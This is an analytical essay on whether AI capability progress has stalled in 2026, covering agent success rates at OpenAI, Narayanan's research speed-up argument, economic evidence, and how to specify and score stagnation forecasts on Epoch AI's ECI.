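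Critics also told Naam that some of the tasks may be impossible. A request may be so unclear, or depend on access that the agent doesn't have, that no model would succeed. If this applies to 30% of requests, the formula becomes

success rate = 0.7 × h/(h + t)

with β at 1. A horizon of 1.3 hours in March and 5.5 hours in October then reproduces all four percentages to within about a point. On the tasks that are possible, the horizon has grown fourfold in seven months, a doubling time of about three and a half months. That is as fast as METR's own trend. Yet no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length, since 30% of them are hopeless. The 30% can't apply equally to every kind of work, because agents managed 79% when watching training runs. Still, it shows that OpenAI's figures fit rapid growth about as well as they fit slow growth.

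Naam's claim concerns the four months from June to October. If growth was steady from March onwards, those four months account for the following:

| Reading of OpenAI's figures | Growth from June to October |
|---|---|
| Length of task with 80% success | 1.2-fold |
| Length of task with 50% success | 1.7-fold |
| Length of possible task with 50% success, if 30% of requests are hopeless | 2.2-fold |
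| METR's trend, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.2-fold |

Naam is right on two of the three readings that real work lagged behind the forecast, but none of the three amounts to a stall. Showing a slowdown would require an earlier growth rate on the same measure, and there isn't one because OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports.

Even that may not be due to the models alone. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. They may have learned to pick jobs that suit agents, which would raise the success rate, or become more ambitious and delegated messier jobs, which would lower it. The period also included OpenAI's summer pause in training, when it placed many more restrictions on the system it used for that work. In August it confined work with its Astra model to more secure environments. An agent that needs permission for more of its steps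 will finish fewer jobs unaided.

The gap can also widen while both horizons grow. If the horizon on tests doubles every four months and the horizon on real work doubles every seven, they grow eightfold and 3.3-fold in a year, so the ratio between them rises by a factor of 2.4. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 20 months before October 2026, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tasks. By Naam's measure, OpenAI's agents in the autumn of 2026 were about as dependable on real research as the best model of early 2025 had been on tests. That delay matters to anyone planning to replace researchers with agents, but it doesn't show that the agents have stopped improving.

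### Faster tasks and faster research

Arvind Narayanan makes a different argument, which would hold even if agents completed every task they were given. In a September note on the Substack account aisnakeoil, he responds to Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. He distinguishes task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), and argues that each can happen without the next.

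Between the tasks that people can specify lies other work, such as deciding what is worth doing and noticing that a result doesn't make sense. Narayanan expects people to keep that work because it is hard to formalise. If agents do a share s of a project k times as fast as people, and people do the rest as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

When agents do half the work at ten times human speed, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Making the agents ten times faster again raises this only to 2.0. This tenfold increase in AI speed would speed up research by 9%, and an observer who judged AI by the company's output would think it had hardly changed.

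Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have been getting more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because people who use similar models tend to arrive at similar ideas. Progress also often becomes clear only in retrospect, so a company may spend years optimising what it can count.

OpenAI accepts part of this. In its September report, OpenAI says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and that computing power is another limit. OpenAI therefore expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

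The weak point is the assumption that s stays constant. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports on interviews with OpenAI's researchers, who complained about agents' poor judgement and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they were asked about in GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents take over half of the remaining human work, s rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the speed-up at k = 10 rises from 1.8 to 3.1. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, which suggests that at least one company's whole process has sped up.

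Narayanan's argument is a reason to expect research output to rise slowly even while capability rises fast, and so to be careful about inferring one from the other. It doesn't support the claim that capability has stalled. He also says that the limits he and his colleagues have seen in AI's creativity and judgement might soon disappear.

### What the Stanford panel says about scaling

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that the 12 panel members conclude that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years, but that new high-quality data is running short and the computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter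 algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The panel in Constantin's article describes one input running out and names three others that it expects to replace it, though readers could easily take the headline, which says scaling "is running out of road", as a forecast of a stall. The panel's account was also out of date, as the panel had predicted ("This report will be out of date by the time you read it"). OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling steeply since February, which one would not expect from a company that had run out of useful data.

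It is blunter about the economics, concluding that "AI is not yet paying its way." Investment in data centres and chips has surpassed that of earlier booms, but the benefits don't show in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. This is the best support for the view that test scores no longer reflect usefulness.

### When economic figures are evidence about capability

National statistics are a very poor way to detect a better model. If people use AI for 5% of all working hours and it saves a fifth of the time, the economy gains about 1%. A model that saves twice as much time adds another 1%, spread over several years as companies adopt it. Ordinary changes in productivity growth could easily hide that. A missing effect in 2026 is therefore evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but almost no evidence about whether this year's models are better than last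 year's.

Companies' returns are an even less direct measure of how good AI models are, because they depend on what AI costs. A firm can lose money on an excellent model if it pays too much for chips or if rivals force it to cut prices.

Revenue is the number of customers multiplied by how much each one uses and the price of that use, and all three can change without a better model. OpenAI found that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. Some of this may be due to new models released in the meantime, but people also learn what the product is good for. That learning could keep revenue growing for a while after models stop improving. Revenue can also fall while models improve. For example, a company that halves its prices and gains 50% more use loses a quarter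 of its revenue.

OpenAI calls the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it the "capability overhang". A company can use this idea to explain disappointing results, because it can attribute any shortfall in value to slow adoption. Sceptics can reasonably ask what evidence would show that the capability isn't there. One test is whether people with strong incentives to use AI and ready access to it find new models more useful. If they don't, slow adoption is a poor explanation for the shortfall.

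OpenAI's own researchers are such people, and their use of agents has risen sharply. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at list prices, and $2,400 worth in October. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that the increase can reflect more expensive models and changes in how agents behave, as well as more activity. An agent that makes no progress for an hour also adds to the total. Fortune (2026) reports that even at OpenAI, a few people ran many agents while most used them sparingly and hesitantly, so use still depends partly on people's habits.

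A better indication is what people would give up to use the models. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median researcher would hypothetically have traded 40% of the team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. This suggests that the agents are of some use, though nobody had to make the trade. Asking the same question about each new model would show whether the models were still becoming more valuable. Revenue could also show this if customers could choose between an old and a new model at fixed prices, since the extra amount they paid would reflect how much they valued the improvement.

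Productivity is the fairest evidence when an experimenter changes only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes such a pilot. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months later. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older one got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

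Because assignment was random, the result can't be explained by better researchers choosing better models, and neither prices nor differences in the task can affect it. The result is direct evidence that a gain in test scores during 2026 came with a gain in usefulness. But the pilot covered only one task, and a program's running time is as easy to measure as anything in a benchmark. Naam's doubts are about messier work, so the experiment would be more informative with a task such as choosing which of ten research ideas to pursue, graded by researchers who don't know which model helped.

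## How to write a stagnation forecast that can be scored fairly

METR's pilot gave a clear answer because METR had chosen the task, the time limit and both models before anyone started work. People who forecast a stall could do the same, but few have. The table compares the eight cases by what people specified before the results came in.

| Case | Claim | Measure | Baseline | End date | Result that would refute it |
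|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's long lead, 2023–24 | Stall | None agreed | GPT-4 | None | A clearly better model |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No massive advance | None | GPT-4 | End of 2024 | Not stated |
| Orion reports, November 2024 | Larger pretraining runs pay off less | Employees' impressions | The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | None | Not stated |
| Newport, August 2025 | Gradual gains | None | GPT-5 | "The next few years" | Not stated |
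| S-curve paper, February 2026 | Levelling off | METR's time horizon | 15 earlier models | "The near future" | A horizon well above about 200 minutes |
| Epoch AI's test, April 2026 | Speed-up | ECI and three others | A straight line through earlier models | Six months after each fit | The straight line predicts best |
| METR's old chart after May 2026 | Apparent stall | METR's time horizon | Claude Mythos Preview | None | None possible above 16 hours |
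| Naam, November 2026 | Real work lags behind tests | Task length at 80% success | Horizons projected from ECI | October 2026 | Similar horizons at work and on tests |

The S-curve and Epoch AI's test were the easiest to judge, because each came with a measure and a result that would count against it. Nobody in any of the eight cases decided beforehand how to score the forecast if companies held back a finished model.

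### Seven things to write down first

Before the period starts, the forecaster should write down:

1. the kind of claim (a stall, a slowdown, a shortfall against someone's forecast, a ceiling, or a lower return on spending)
2. the measure and who publishes it
3. the baseline, which can be a named model or a trend line
4. the first and last day
5. the smallest gain that would prove the forecast wrong
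6. which kinds of improvement count
7. what happens if the test saturates, companies withhold releases, or the publisher changes the measure

The kind of claim largely determines the rest. Nobody can judge a slowdown, for example, without an earlier rate.

The last item can decide whether a forecast is scored as correct, because ECI scores can change whenever Epoch AI adds new results. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in the September 2026 scores. A forecast that GPT-5.2 wouldn't beat Gemini 3 Pro would have been right in December and wrong in September, although neither model had changed.

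GPT-6 Astra's score also changed, from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in the November issue by Bogaart and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in the November issue, 5 points above Astra, but the gap looks like 8 points if Astra's score is taken from Lee's analysis. The forecaster should take both scores from the same table on a date fixed in advance.

### Flaws in existing questions

The survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 grew out of an argument like the ones in this report's cases. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), people were debating at the end of 2024 whether scaling was hitting a wall. The survey's questions had numbers and a deadline, which made them better than most claims in the press, but they still had problems.

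The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. People who answered after that knew about a jump that earlier respondents had to guess. The starting figure for AI revenue, $4.7 billion, was also out of date, because OpenAI's part of it came from August. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have said $14 billion from the first figure and $19 billion from the second.

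Another question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people too effectively. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer. The final result on RE-Bench, the machine-learning test, came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, although Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. Incomplete testing favours anyone who forecasts a stall, because a better model can't set a record if nobody tests it.

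The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) addresses slow progress more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). One question offers scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. A critic objected that even the slow scenario came close to AGI, which leaves no suitable answer for someone who expects a stall.

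The same question asks what percentage of the panel will say in 2030 that each scenario fits best, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is. A respondent who answers 30% for slow progress may think there is a 30% chance that progress will be slow and that everyone will then agree it was. Or she may be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 30% of the panel to read the descriptions differently and choose slow. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out an error involving this framing.

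People can also exploit loose wording. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The sceptic and the believer can reduce that risk if, before they sign, each looks for ways to win on a technicality and they rewrite any wording that allows it.

### Which improvements count

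People who argue about a plateau often disagree about which gains count, and the most common example is gains from using more computation per answer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 on the firm's own index, but at its highest setting the model took an average of 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, the most of any model with a listed cost. A sceptic can say that some of that score came from Anthropic letting the model run longer. A believer can reply that $26.54 pays for about 16 minutes of work by a professional who charges $100 an hour, so the result is cheap if the task would take that person all morning.

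A spending limit settles most questions about how much computation the AI may use. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026, posted on Planned Obsolescence, let the AI spend about as much as a person would charge for the same task. The bet between Marcus and Brundage also has a limit. The ECI doesn't hold computation fixed. Epoch AI's 2025 scores list GPT-5 at a "high" setting and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", so some of the gain between them may come from longer reasoning.

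The believer and the sceptic may also disagree about whether better tools around the same model count as improvement. The believer counts them because people use AI with tools, so better tools let them do more. The sceptic sees them as ordinary software engineering, which could continue for years after the models themselves had stopped improving. Testers can separate the effect of the tools from that of the model by giving the old model the new tools. If the old model's score rises from 40% to 50%, and the new model scores 60% with the same tools, the tools account for half of the 20-point gain.

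Prices are easier to judge. In the *Epoch Brief* of 8 October, Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A sceptic can accept that and still say that a cheaper model is no cleverer. But lower prices can improve results where a computer can check the work, because they pay for more attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in four independent attempts 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), so a fourfold price cut greatly increases what a fixed budget can do, though it doesn't raise the limit for someone who could already afford four attempts.

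Gains in mathematics and code cause the most serious disagreement. The sceptic can point to Hong's test of real work, in which even the two models at the top of the ECI fell short. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, though he recommends it for difficult or long tasks. The believer can answer that mathematics and programming are real work, and that "AI has stopped improving" is false if AI has improved at either.

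Both can be right, because they are defending answers to different claims:

| Improvement | "AI can do no more than a year ago" | "The models themselves are no better" | "A dollar buys no more AI work" | "AI is no better at ordinary office work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per answer | Counts, up to a spending limit | Doesn't count | Counts if the gain is worth the extra cost | Counts if office work improves |
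| Better tools | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts if office work improves |
| Lower prices | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Gains only in mathematics and code | Counts | Counts | Counts for that work | Doesn't count |

A forecaster who has the last column in mind shouldn't rely on the ECI alone. The Remote Labor Index would be a closer match, since it consists of paid freelance projects.

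### A forecast that starts from 174

Suppose a sceptic forecasts a stall on the ECI, starting from Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174. At 15 points a year, the record would be about 181.5 after six months and 189 after twelve. At half that rate, it would be about 178 and 181.5. In a stall, it would stay at 174.

The gain that would refute the forecast has to be larger than the error in the scores. If each score has an independent error of about 2 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of 2.8 points. A new model that is no better than the old one would then score at least 5 points higher only about 4% of the time. So 179 is a reasonable mark, though a year brings several chances for a lucky score. If seven new models were all exactly as good as Claude Fable 5.2, at least one would reach 179 about one time in six. A sceptic could ask for 180, which cuts the risk to about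 one in twelve.

The Epoch AI scores of September 2026 show how long earlier forecasts of this kind would have lasted:

| Baseline | Released | First model at least 5 points higher | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | o1-mini | 18 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | o1-mini | Under 3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | GPT-5 | Nearly 8 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 months |
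| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3½ months |

A six-month stagnation forecast would have come true for o1, even though the record rose by 4.8 points in that time. A twelve-month forecast would have come true only for GPT-4, whose year at the top was flat. These results and the earlier calculation of how many months of scores are needed for a verdict both support a twelve-month deadline.

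Six months is also a problem because the score of 174 is unusually high for its date. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 168 in mid-November, and its 90% range for the next record was about 164.5 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point". If the score was lucky or the model exceptional, and the frontier otherwise continues along the old line at 14 points a year, the line won't reach 174 until April 2027. The record could therefore stay flat for five months without any slowdown.

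The next table compares the two starting points. Where the line is still below 174, Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the record.

| Pace after November 2026 | May 2027, starting from 174 | May 2027, starting from 168 | November 2027, starting from 174 | November 2027, starting from 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 174 | 174 | 174 | 174 |
| Half the usual rate | 178 | 174 | 181.5 | 175 |
| Usual rate | 181.5 | 175 | 189 | 182 |

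A record of about 182 in November 2027 could mean half speed from the higher start or full speed from the lower one. Two honest people could look at that number and reach opposite verdicts about a slowdown. The verdicts that each date allows are therefore quite limited:

| Record | Verdict on 9 May 2027 | Verdict on 9 November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 179 | None | The stall forecast came true; progress may only have slowed |
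| 179 to 184 | No stall; pace undecided | No stall; pace undecided |
| 185 or more | No stall; half speed very unlikely | No stall; half speed unlikely |

In May the sceptic can lose but can't yet win.

To forecast a slowdown, the two sides should ask a separate question that doesn't depend on the starting level. They could name the leading companies, take every flagship model those companies release during the twelve months, and fit a straight line to the scores. They should leave out Claude Fable 5.2, because an exceptionally high first point would flatten the line. A slope below 11 points a year, roughly midway between 7.5 and 15, would count as a slowdown. With seven or eight models, the slope has a standard error of about 2.5 points a year, so the verdict would be wrong about 7% of the time if the true rate were either 7.5 or 15. If the true rate were 11, the two verdicts would be equally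 likely.

The stall forecast could then read as follows:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | No company will release a model that clearly beats Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Measure | The ECI as Epoch AI publishes it on 9 January 2028, with both scores from the same table |
| Period | 10 November 2026 to 9 November 2027 |
| Refuted by | A score at least 5 points above Claude Fable 5.2's score in that table |
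| What counts | Any gain on the index, at the settings Epoch AI uses; price changes don't count |
| Saturation | If the tests are too easy to score a new model, a harder test named at the start decides |
| Withheld models | A model counts if Epoch AI has scored it, even if the public can't use it |
| Long pauses | No result if two of the three leading companies publicly hold back new flagships for more than three months |

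The terms allow two months between the last release and the verdict because testers need time to run a new model. They also use the gap between the two models rather than the figure of 179, so a revision that raises every score by 3 points can't refute the forecast. If Epoch AI changed the units, the two sides would have to convert the 5 points to the new units. Barry's new method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. Epoch AI puts that probability at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. A forecast could instead require a probability of 95%, which wouldn't depend on the units and would allow for errors that the two scores share.

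Without the saturation clause, a model that solved nearly everything might not qualify for the index, and the sceptic would win because the AI was too good. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so some current benchmarks may saturate before the deadline.

The clauses on releases matter even more for this baseline, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models and offers the same underlying model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Under these terms, either version of a future model would count. Because two companies must announce the pause publicly, the believer would find it hard to claim "no result" afterwards to avoid being marked wrong.

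### Probabilities and the Brier score

The sceptic and the believer shouldn't just say yes or no. Suppose the sceptic gives the stall forecast a 70% chance of coming true and the believer gives it 10%. The Brier score measures how far each probability was from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

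| Outcome | Sceptic (70%) | Believer (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| The stall forecast comes true | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| It fails | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honesty, because forecasters get their lowest (best) expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 30% and says so, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. It rises to 0.25 if she says 10% to sound bolder, and to 0.37 if she says 70%.

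One question cannot settle which forecaster is the better judge of AI, but the result should shift opinion. The sceptic gave a better model a 30% chance of coming out, and the believer gave it 90%. If one comes out, that would not discredit the sceptic, but an onlooker who had trusted them equally should now favour the believer by three to one. If the stall forecast comes true, the onlooker should favour the sceptic by seven to one.

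More questions make it easier to tell which forecaster is better, and the number needed depends on how much the forecasters disagree. If each event in a series really has a 10% chance, a forecaster who always says 30% will score worse than one who always says 10%, by an average of 0.04 per question. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.12 across questions, so it takes (2 × 0.12/0.04)², or 36, independent questions for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. If the first forecaster says 70% instead of 30%, four questions are enough.

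Ten questions about AI in the same year aren't independent, because one unexpectedly good model can determine the answers to most of them. Collecting results over many years is slow. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that only 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023, partly because some ran for more than six years.

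Even contests with many questions can end without a clear winner. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, on a different scoring scale. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

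Forecasters have mostly expected too little progress, and they did so before the current argument began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament and finds that the participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress.

The 2025 survey's forecasts were better on benchmarks, with some too high and others too low, but respondents badly underestimated revenue. Epoch AI adds that the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. But respondents overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, when about 0.6% did.

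The largest misses were in forecasts for 2026. The next table draws on Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, except for the ECI forecast, which is Cotra's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
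| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most of the LEAP panel) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| ECI record | 169 by the end of 2026 (Cotra) | 174 by 9 November 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's ECI forecast started from the record of 154 and extended the recent trend of 15.5 points a year. That forecast would have been almost exactly right in October, when Astra held the record.

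The most striking error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI released a proof of one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

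Some people expected too much. Cotra reports on Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark, though her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far below the actual $30.5 billion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd found that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. He also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now.

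Todd's list isn't a random sample, and he wrote it shortly after a run of unusually strong results. A similar article in August 2025, when GPT-5 had disappointed people, would probably have had a different headline. Forecasters who have been too low may also overcorrect, so past underestimates don't guarantee another one. Still, this record fits the believer's 10% better than the sceptic's 70%. So does the rule that a trend will last about as long as it already has, which gives a trend that began in 2019 a 12% chance of ending within a year. A sceptic can reasonably go higher, but should name the limit that will stop progress before November 2027, such as a shortage of chips, and explain why companies won't find a way around it in time.
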